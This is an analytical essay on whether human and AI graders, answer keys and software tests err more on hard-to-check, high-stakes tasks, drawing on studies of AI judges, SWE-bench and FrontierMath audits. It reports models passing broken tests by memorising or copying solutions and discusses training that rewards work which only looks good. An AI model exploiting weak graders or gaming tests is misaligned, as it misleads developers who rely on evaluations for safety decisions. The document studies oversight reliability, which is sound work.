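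The formula gives some reason for optimism when the stakes are high, because 5/(5 + *r*) shrinks as *r* grows. If a hidden failure does only a little extra harm, raters have to be almost certain of it before honesty is the better strategy, but if *r* is 45, a suspicion just over 10% is enough. Raters who know that a hidden failure would be disastrous are therefore harder to exploit. They lose this protection if they underestimate the disaster, as Cotra thinks people often do.

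### Is valuable work harder to check?

If training favours appearances on hard-to-check tasks, the damage depends on how much those tasks matter, and Greenblatt argues that some matter a great deal. As he describes it, the best current plan for managing the risks of advanced AI is to automate much of safety research, probably in a hurry, and soon afterwards to hand nearly all of it to AIs. Those AIs would have to assess risks, decide what to work on and judge whether their successors were trustworthy. People already find safety research hard to judge, and they would have to judge a huge amount of it, produced by systems that had learned to make their work look good.

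He doubts commercial pressure will solve this, though he isn't sure. Companies have strong reasons to make AI good at improving AI, but they could do that by collecting better labels for the parts that are fairly easy to verify, or by concentrating on goals that have a clear metric. Neither would help much with conceptual safety work. Research judgement and business strategy are similarly hard to grade, because the outcome of a decision can depend on luck as well as on how good the decision was.

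Value and checking difficulty don't always go together, and the indistinguishability argument doesn't require them to. A proof that a train's braking software can never enter a dangerous state might save lives, and a computer can check every step of it. Much routine work is hard to check and worth little. For example, nobody can establish which of two birthday messages is better, and the choice hardly matters.

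Leike disputes the premise for alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* he lists areas where researchers can already measure progress. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, where researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope it will do better than those labels. The usual measure is how much a method closes the performance gap between training on weak labels and training on correct ones. If the model scores 60% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, a method that brings it to 80% has closed two-thirds of the gap. Leike says the same measure works for scalable oversight, and that researchers can use automated attacks to measure progress on keeping untrustworthy models under control. In other areas, researchers could write a marking scheme, train against it, and refine it until it became hard to exploit.

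This weakens the claim that safety research as a whole cannot be checked. But calculating the recovered gap requires the correct labels, and people want these methods for tasks where they have none. A high score shows that a method works where the answers are known, but somebody still has to judge whether it will work elsewhere. Refining a marking scheme until models stop exploiting it is also the kind of repeated hardening that worries ARC, because researchers can fix only the exploits they discover.

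A more general objection to the pessimist's view is that people check important work more carefully. Financial auditors deliberately plan their checks around a materiality threshold, which is roughly the size of misstatement that could change a reader's decisions. Comparing how hard two tasks are to check assumes equal effort on each, but graders can spend ten minutes on a birthday message and ten hours on a bridge design.

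Extra effort could change the sign of the covariance. The earlier example had 900 small tasks with stakes of 1 and 100 large ones with stakes of 100. If ten minutes of checking gives an error rate of 10% on the small tasks and 30% on the large ones, the total loss is 3,090. If ten hours of checking cuts the error rate on the large tasks to 5%, the loss falls to 590. Errors are then rarer on the large tasks, even though those tasks are still harder to check.

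Auditors have advantages that graders of AI work often lack. They can ask a bank to confirm a balance, and they can see from the accounts roughly which items are large. A developer may not know in advance which piece of advice will matter. The extra work also multiplies in training, where the policy writes many answers to each task. Checking eight answers to each of the 100 large tasks for ten hours per answer would take 8,000 hours, and the developer would need new grades as the policy changed. For a task like the hospital merger, ten hours of checking might help very little.

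The pessimist could still be right even if most valuable work is easy to check. Suppose that 90 of the 100 large tasks are like formal proofs, with an error rate of 1%, and the other ten are strategic decisions that the grader gets wrong half the time. With 90 errors on the small tasks, the total loss is 680, and errors are still less common on large tasks than on small ones. But if each strategic decision has stakes of 1,000 instead of 100, the loss is 5,180, nearly all of it from about five wrong verdicts, and the covariance is positive. The dispute may therefore depend on a few tasks that are too rare to affect an average error rate much and too hard to check for anyone to be sure how often the grader gets them wrong.

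## Whether human and AI judges err more on harder problems

Nobody knows how often graders misjudge advice about hospital mergers, but researchers can count a grader's mistakes on problems with known answers by hiding those answers from it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 AI models this way. The judges rejected right answers far more often on hard problems than on easy ones. How often they accepted wrong answers depended mainly on the strength of the model that wrote them.

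### How the study measured difficulty

Each of the 15 models, 14 open ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o, served as both solver and judge. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 multiple-choice problems in logic and science. Every model answered every problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues measured each problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers across the models, then divided the problems into four equal groups from hardest to easiest.

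For each problem, each judge then read eight answers from each solver, four right and four wrong if the solver had produced enough of both. The judge decided whether each answer was correct without seeing an answer key.

### Right answers to hard problems

Judges rejected correct answers steadily less often as problems got easier, across families of judges and in all three subject areas. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. In mathematics, the pattern also held for a much larger judge and for two other sets of judging instructions. It held again when Zhou and colleagues estimated difficulty without the answer key, from how much eight answers by a small model disagreed with each other.

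Their main explanation is that a judge without an answer key solves the problem itself and compares answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up the same. Bob chooses from six balls, and returning either of the two that share a colour makes the bags match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The models got this right only 7.5% of the time. When GPT-4o judged a correct solution, it correctly counted two suitable balls out of six, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and marked the solution wrong.

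Zhou and colleagues had another model search GPT-4o's written reasoning for slips like this one. The slips became more common as problems got harder, and they appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. By this count, mistakes in solving the problems explain many of the false rejections, but not most.

Some of the other grading errors may not be errors. The study counted an answer as right if the final result matched the key, but told judges to look for any mistakes, so a judge that failed a solution for a faulty step was following its instructions even if the final result was right.

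Such lucky solutions are much more common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians check AI solutions step by step. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets. If the judges noticed even some of these faulty steps, the 49.0% figure overstates how often they marked sound solutions wrong. Faulty answer keys would inflate it too, because few solvers match a wrong key and the problem then looks hard.

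A judge that grades multiple-choice questions by solving them itself and comparing answers can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then marks every right answer wrong, and it passes half of the wrong answers because they match its own. Its accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found accuracy below 50% on hard reasoning problems, some of which have three options. They didn't find it in mathematics, where many more wrong answers are possible, so a solver and a judge who are both wrong are less likely to agree.

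### Wrong answers from strong solvers

Comparing a solver's answer with their own may also explain why judges' false-acceptance rate did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty. A judge that wrongly gets 1/5 will still correctly reject a wrong answer of 1/4, even though it doesn't understand the problem.

A judge that passes the same share of wrong answers at every difficulty still passes more of them on hard problems, because solvers get more of those problems wrong. Suppose a judge passes 30% of wrong answers at every difficulty and has the false-rejection rates that Gupta and Joshi report. If solvers are right 10% of the time on the hardest problems and 95% of the time on the easiest, the judge gives 319 wrong verdicts per 1,000 answers on the hardest and about 21 on the easiest. Zhou and colleagues' samples don't show this effect because they contain equal numbers of right and wrong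 answers wherever possible.

AI judges catch fewer wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues took one wrong answer to each problem from every solver, so harder problems can't account for the drop. It appeared with nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas.

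Weak solvers make mistakes that are easy to see. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The judge rejected the answer. Zhou and colleagues used an AI model to check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers, and found that these flaws became less common as solvers got stronger. A strong solver is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there.

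Part of the drop may come from the resemblance between solver and judge. Alibaba developed both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, whereas Meta developed Llama. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judges pass more wrong answers when the solver's answers resemble their own. It also found that better problem solvers passed more wrong answers from themselves and closely related models, though slightly fewer from other families. A developer that has its best model grade that same model's work is therefore using a judge that is especially likely to pass the mistakes the developer most needs to catch.

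Two studies from 2026 found that capable models' mistakes are hard to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* examined whether the explanations models give with their answers help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger models and those with further training gave many more right answers, but their explanations were no more helpful and sometimes less so, particularly when the answer was wrong. Most of the raters were AI models, though a small study with people gave similar results.

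*HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well AI models detect fake references. Two models caught between 87% and 94% of the fakes made by altering existing references, but only 72% to 73% of the 90 fakes written by GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 caught 66% of the fakes it had written. That would fit Lu and colleagues' finding about resemblance, but the difference between GPT-5.1 and the other two models is only about six references.

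### Judges that reason at length

Most of the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study wrote fairly short explanations before giving a verdict. Many current models reason at length first, and an appendix tests two such judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode. Like the other judges, they rejected more right answers on harder problems. They also accepted more wrong answers on harder problems in all three subject areas, which the other judges had not done consistently.

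This result supports the pessimist more than the main one does and is more relevant to current practice, although it comes from two models in one family. Possibly, long reasoning lets a judge solve easy problems reliably, which helps it grade both wrong and right answers, but would help less on problems the judge still can't solve. The reasoning judges also remained worse at catching mistakes by strong solvers than by weak ones.

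Using a better problem-solver as the judge doesn't necessarily improve grading on hard problems. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose with its ability to solve them, but on hard problems it levelled off. Among mathematics problems with an average solve rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both were about 70% accurate as judges.

Zhou and colleagues also used judges as filters, keeping only the answers that a judge had approved. Filtering with GPT-4o helped weak and middling solvers most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, it cut the gap between a smaller and a larger model from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. On hard problems, and with strong solvers, filtering raised the share of correct answers by about ten percentage points at most, and GPT-4o did little better than a judge many times smaller. Yet these are the cases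 where Leike's argument that judging is easier than producing would be most useful.

### Tasks that are easier to judge than to do

His argument works better for some tasks than others. Lu and colleagues found that judges did best, relative to solvers, on two sets of school mathematics problems, on Sudoku and on 3SAT, a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions. Solving a Sudoku can take a lot of trial and error, but checking a solution only means looking for repeated digits. Judges had less of an advantage on questions about science, social science and everyday facts, because checking an answer, such as a figure for the boiling point of bromine, takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

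Lu and colleagues also conclude that easily solved tasks tend to be easy to judge. This is partly arithmetic, because a judge that marks every answer correct is accurate exactly as often as the solvers are right.

A second measure in the study avoids this problem. It is the share of right answers among those the judge passes minus the share of right answers overall, so a judge that passes everything scores zero on any task. When the solver and judge were different models, this score was also higher on easier tasks, even though easy tasks leave less room for improvement. When models judged their own answers, the score had essentially no relationship to how easy the task was.

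### Steps and proofs

Human experts also find harder problems harder to judge. In Zheng and colleagues' study, three people with doctoral-level mathematics knowledge looked for the first faulty step in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth were added until three agreed. On flawed solutions, the first three agreed 66.7% of the time for grade-school problems but 47.8% of the time for the hardest set. On sound solutions, the figures were 95.9% and 80.1%.

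Disagreement only roughly indicates error, since two experts can both reject a solution but differ about where it first goes wrong. The flawed solutions to the hardest problems averaged 8.6 steps, against 5.3 for the grade-school ones, so experts had more steps to differ over. On the other hand, the percentages leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed. The experts also had reference solutions, because they had hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem themselves. In fewer than 1% of cases, they found no fault in a solution whose final answer was wrong, and most of these cases were olympiad-level problems.

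*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 AI judges on harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which had no short final answer to look up. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions, and the judges then tried to reproduce the experts' marks. The best judge, GPT-5, averaged 86.5% accuracy over sound and faulty steps. GPT-4.1 averaged 56.2%, little better than guessing.

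The weaker judges failed by marking nearly every step as correct. Judging by its published scores, GPT-4.1 passed about 98% of sound steps and about 86% of faulty ones. One specialised step-checker scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify at finding the first error. It isn't clear how much of that drop is due to difficulty, because Hard2Verify also has stronger solvers and more open-ended problems. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that stronger solvers alone could lower the score considerably.

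Judges of complete proofs make similar mistakes. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared small open models with leading ones. The small models missed errors in flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but the rates at which the two groups rejected sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a judge repeated the flawed reasoning word for word and approved it. One prompt brought missed errors close to zero for most models, but a judge that failed nearly every proof would also miss very few errors.

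False acceptance therefore looks like the greater danger on proofs, whereas difficulty mainly increased false rejections on problems with short answers. The likely reason is that a proof has no final result to compare. A judge that can't solve a short-answer problem will still reject most wrong answers because they differ from its own, but it can't use that check on a fluent proof that it can't follow. Most of the work that worries pessimists, such as research or strategic advice, is more like a proof than a short answer.

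### Whether the judge or the task matters more

An optimist could reply that errors depend more on the judge than on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no checks of long AI outputs, either research reports or records of coding agents at work. One check was whether the agent had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The best judges averaged 94.7% accuracy on the reports and 89.4% on the coding records, close to the human reference scores of 94.5% and 90.5%.

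The errors of three leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Peng and colleagues conclude that failures come more from each judge's tendencies than from the difficulty of the check. If that is right, a developer could eliminate many errors by combining different judges.

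Their conclusion is partly right, but the judges' errors overlap much more than they would if difficulty played no role. On the reports, the three judges had an average error rate of about 7.4%. If "overlap" means the checks that two judges both got wrong, as a share of those either got wrong, then the 16.1% overlap implies that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 28% of the time, nearly four times the average rate. On the coding records, another judge is also wrong about 34% of the time, compared with an average error rate of about 13%. Most errors are individual, but some checks are harder for all three judges.

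Other judges have more errors in common. In *HALLMARK*, two models were both wrong about 274 of 1,119 references and disagreed about another 225, so by the same measure their errors overlapped by 55%. Most of the shared errors were rejections of genuine references, but both models also missed the same 30 fakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. Combining judges removes their individual errors, so the remaining errors are concentrated on tasks that most of the judges find hard.

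Peng and colleagues had also removed about 6% of the original checks because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify from the evidence. This was sensible, since the study needed reliable correct verdicts. But it means the low overlap was measured on checks where careful people can usually agree, and some of the pessimist's most important cases would have been among the checks they removed.

### Hard problems and important ones

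These studies give good support to the first part of the pessimist's claim, that graders err more where work is hard to judge. They can't test the second part, that those errors fall on the most consequential tasks, because none of them measures stakes. Each study weights all wrong verdicts equally, so it remains unknown whether graders err more or less often when the stakes are higher.

Peng and colleagues' results bear a little more directly on the question because they separate checks of a report's format from checks of its logic, which usually matters more to the reader. GPT-5.4 was less accurate on logic (86.4%) than on format (95.1%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally accurate on logic (95.7%) and format (95.6%).

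*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on work with more obvious consequences, checking whether the cases cited in legal documents support the claims made about them. The study planted errors that ranged from easy to hard to detect. Models did well on the easy ones. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 caught 82.0% of all the planted errors in lawyers' briefs but only 59.8% of those in court opinions, and it wrongly flagged 13% to 14% of the sound citations. These detection rates count every missed error equally, whether it could lose a client's case or would make no difference to it.

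## What audits of answer keys and software tests show

The studies of AI judges counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the answer key, but answer keys can be wrong too, and so can software tests. In 2026, auditors who rechecked some well-known benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models) found far more faults than earlier estimates had suggested. The fault rate was highest among tasks that models fail, but much of that pattern comes from how the auditors chose the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that grading errors fall on the hardest tasks.

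### Working code that fails its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a fix. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees, and the solution has to pass all of them. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works.

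OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second round of checks. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

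The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, bad enough to make a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers have written into their code. The Pylint developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import this function by name, although the task description never mentions it. A model that fixes the diagrams correctly but gives its function another name fails with an import error.

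The tests for one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, are too broad. The original fix dealt with three separate problems in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often solved that one correctly and failed on the other two. A minor detail such as a function's name can also change whether an entire solution passes.

### Why failed tasks contain so many faulty tests

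The 59.4% figure doesn't show that faulty tests are more common on hard tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had failed them. Since faulty tests make models fail, an audit of failed tasks would find a high rate of faults even if the faults were spread randomly across all tasks.

On the same benchmark, broken tests that no solution can pass account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks have such tests. A model that solves half of the 900 sound tasks fails 450 of them and all 100 broken ones, so broken tests account for 18% of its failures. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks fails only 90 of them, and the share rises to 53%. For a model that solves 99% of the sound tasks, the share is 92%.

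OpenAI's results match what random faults would produce. The engineers found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59%. If these are the only faulty tasks, o3 consistently solved all but 56 of the 418 sound ones, or 87%. If 82 broken tasks were placed at random among 500, they would make up about 59% of the failures of a model with that success rate on sound tasks.

The 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole set, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. That is already higher than the 5% to 10% error rate that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* reports that estimate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

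Auditing the other 362 tasks would give a better estimate of the overall fault rate, but it wouldn't settle whether faults are more common in hard tasks. If difficulty is measured by how often models fail a task, a trivial task with a broken test counts as hard. A fair comparison needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the tests, such as engineers' estimates of how long each fix should take.

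Models also pass some broken tests. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a guess that this parameter was added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, so the model's knowledge of it evidently came from training. A model's score on a task like this depends partly on whether the solution was in its training data.

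### Tests that pass incomplete code

An audit of failures will also miss most false acceptances. If a test is too lenient, wrong solutions pass, and the task looks easy. Such tasks would mostly be among the 362 that o3 solved consistently, which the engineers didn't check.

OpenAI did look for lenient tests in its next audit, which covered SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks that it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then examined each flagged task in detail, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

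Some of the faults were minor. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description specified one space where the hidden test required two.

The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. One possible reason is that an overly strict test produces failed attempts that reviewers can see, while a reviewer can only spot a lenient test by thinking of something it should have checked.

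The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than should be possible if the broken tests reject correct work as described. Excluding tasks whose tests were too lenient, the agents found 170 with faults that should make correct work fail. A perfect programmer who failed all 170 would score 76.7%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 26 of them. It might have guessed the names the tests required or memorized the original code. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

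False rejections understate a model's ability and this kind of cheating overstates it, so the overall score could be too low or too high. OpenAI uses such results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and it has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an informal post, used a random sample of 100 tasks, unlike either OpenAI audit. Its author reviewed the tasks with help from Claude. The author first identifies lenient tests as the most common problem, but later says it was "requirements inflation", in which the instructions list details that the tests never check. Both lead to false acceptance, since a solution can ignore those details and still pass.

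One task with lenient tests was to let people register on a forum with only an invitation and no email address. Both tests supplied an email address, so they didn't check the main requirement. In another task, the tests came from a version of the software in which the operator for "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of". These tests fail a correct solution and pass one that repeats the bug.

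This is weaker evidence than a review by several engineers, and the post doesn't give a rate for each fault. A commenter who says he audited the entire benchmark found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. Still, lenient tests are much more prominent in the random sample than in the audit of o3's failures, which had no separate category for them. Measuring how often wrong code passes requires reviewing code that has passed.

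### Corrections to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a better test of whether faults are concentrated in hard tasks, because Epoch AI reviewed the whole benchmark instead of only the failures, and mathematicians rated the problems' difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. The first three tiers range from undergraduate mathematics to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 has research-level problems. Models submit a number or other mathematical object, and a program checks it.

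In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and was having people check them. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, by June Epoch had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, so 128 of 300, or 43%, had been faulty. In Tier 4 it had corrected 12 and removed seven, or 38% of the 50 problems.

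Errors were no more common in Tier 4, the hardest tier, so these figures don't support the idea that errors are concentrated among the hardest problems. However, Tier 4 has only 50 problems, and the difference of five percentage points could easily be chance.

However, Epoch removed 14% of the problems in Tier 4 and 1.7% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch doesn't explain in the changelog why it removed some problems and corrected others. If it removed the ones it couldn't repair, the right answers were harder to establish in Tier 4, even though mistakes were no more frequent there.

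Reviewers may also have missed more errors in Tier 4, which would hide a higher error rate among the hardest problems. Epoch AI says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 was also added later, so its authors and reviewers may have been more careful from the start.

Epoch's earlier estimates show how easily reviewers can miss errors in work this hard. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark and reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the question and faults in the answer key or the checking program. By then, Epoch knew of uncorrected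 errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. Eight months later, it had found errors in 42% of the problems.

The most likely explanation for the increase is that the earlier reviewers overlooked most of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", which suggests that most of them affected the verdict. Some of the increase could still come from counting less serious errors, since the changelog doesn't list what each correction changed.

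Errors in an answer key are also harder to notice when models solve few of the problems. When FrontierMath was announced, no model solved more than 2% of its problems. At that rate, a problem with a faulty key looks like any other hard problem. Once strong models repeatedly give the same answer and it differs from the key, reviewers have a reason to check the key.

A faulty answer key affects only solvers who can get the problem right. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to a Tier 4 problem. Epoch lists GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 as the models that had solved it. The error did not lower weaker models' scores, because their answers were wrong. False rejections on the hardest problems can therefore make the best models look closer to the rest than they are.

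Epoch AI reports that scores rose for all models after the June corrections, while the rankings stayed similar. This suggests that most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. If the old keys had accepted many wrong answers, correcting them would have lowered some scores.

The old error estimate also affected how Epoch AI interpreted failures. In October 2025, it calculated that models had between them solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once, and guessed that unlimited attempts would raise this to at most 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. With a fault rate of 43%, faulty problems could account for all of that 20%, especially since they would tend to go unsolved.

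### When the judge has the answer key

Even with a correct key, a judge has to decide whether an answer matches it. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician first read every problem twice, edited 647, often just to fix the formatting, and marked 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading. Some of the 247 lacked a picture, and others asked for a proof or an estimate, although the judge would look for one exact answer.

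Five leading models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Their answers were marked by Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model made for grading this benchmark, and by GPT-5 mini, a more capable model. Both could see the reference answers, unlike the judges that worked without a key.

The table gives each model's score from Omni-Judge minus its score from GPT-5 mini, in percentage points. The columns divide the problems into four groups by difficulty.

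| Model | Easiest quarter | Second | Third | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |

For the first three models, the gap between the judges grew steadily as the problems got harder. For the other two, Omni-Judge was the stricter judge on easy problems and the more lenient one on the hardest. Ballon and colleagues conclude that disagreement rises with difficulty for every model, but for GPT-5 the gap is the same size in the easiest and hardest quarters.

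The gap between two judges' scores can hide most of their disagreements, and it isn't an error rate. Omni-Judge's and GPT-5 mini's overall scores for GPT-5 differed by about one percentage point, or 44 answers, but the two judges disagreed on 338 answers. Omni-Judge must have failed about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini passed, and passed about 147 that GPT-5 mini failed.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of these 338 disagreements to find out which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where neither the problem nor the key was faulty, mainly because it couldn't tell whether two answers were equivalent. The widening gaps in the table therefore probably mean that Omni-Judge made more mistakes on harder problems. This is an inference, since the mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers and didn't report their results by difficulty.

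Omni-Judge both accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. If the sample was typical, it passed about 43 of the 100 answers, and GPT-5 mini failed those same answers. GPT-5 mini was wrong in only 12 of the 100 cases, so roughly 30 of the answers that Omni-Judge passed were wrong, even though it had the answer key.

Comparing an answer with a key can itself be hard. In an easy case, Omni-Judge marked a model's answer of (3 + √93)/6 wrong because it failed to match it to the key, 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number. In a harder case, the key was a sum of *n* terms, and GPT-5 had reduced it to *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. GPT-5 mini correctly accepted this, but two expert mathematicians used a group of AI models to help verify that the expressions were equal.

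A better judge can also do worse when the key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, none with a number above 3. But 9 and 2 also work, because 17 divides 85, and there are infinitely many other pairs. GPT-5's answer described them all. GPT-5 mini, the better judge, followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it correct for the wrong reasons.

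Eleven of the 100 disagreements involved a wrong or incomplete key, and three involved a badly posed question. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because two judges are more likely to disagree when the key is faulty. Ballon and colleagues didn't audit the keys themselves, partly because the information needed to establish the correct answer isn't available for some problems, including some of the hardest.

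Disagreements between judges also can't reveal mistakes they share. Of the 61 problems that originally had a picture, GPT-5 correctly said that 28 couldn't be solved without the picture. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 of these responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Both judges also marked many good estimates wrong, including one that would have earned 18.44 points out of 20 in the original contest.

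### Comparing benchmarks

If faulty answer keys and tests occurred mainly on hard tasks, harder benchmarks should have more of them. The audits seem to show this for mathematics, but they looked for different things.

| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, olympiad problems | All the questions, but not the answer keys | 5.6% unsuitable for ordinary grading |
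| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | 59.4% of those checked, at least 16% of the set |
| SWE-bench Pro, longer coding tasks | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by an automated filter | 27.4% (agents) or 34.1% (engineers) of the set |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | All 300 problems, including keys | 43% corrected or removed |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | All 50 problems, including keys | 38% corrected or removed |

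The Omni-MATH figure excludes faulty answer keys, which were among the errors Epoch looked for in FrontierMath. The figure would almost certainly be higher if Ballon and colleagues had checked the keys. The two coding benchmarks differ in task length, but also in how the auditors selected tasks and whether they looked for lenient tests.

Easier benchmarks can have high error rates too. Ballon and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Edwin Chen that found errors in 36% of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The method of checking can affect the measured error rate as much as the difficulty of the tasks does. Epoch's estimate of the share of faulty problems in FrontierMath rose from about 5% to 42%, an increase about as large as the difference between Omni-MATH and FrontierMath in the table.

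## Whether the flaws that reviewers miss are small or serious

A faulty answer key makes the grade for a whole task unreliable. Reviewers can also miss individual flaws within a piece of work, and missing a wrong drug dose does more harm than missing a typing error. Some researchers plant flaws in good answers and see which ones lower a judge's score. Others take real AI work that has already passed a test and ask experts what is wrong with it. The studies of planted flaws give more support to the view that reviewers miss serious flaws, while the studies of real code give more support to the view that the missed flaws are small.

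### False answers, short answers and bad grammar

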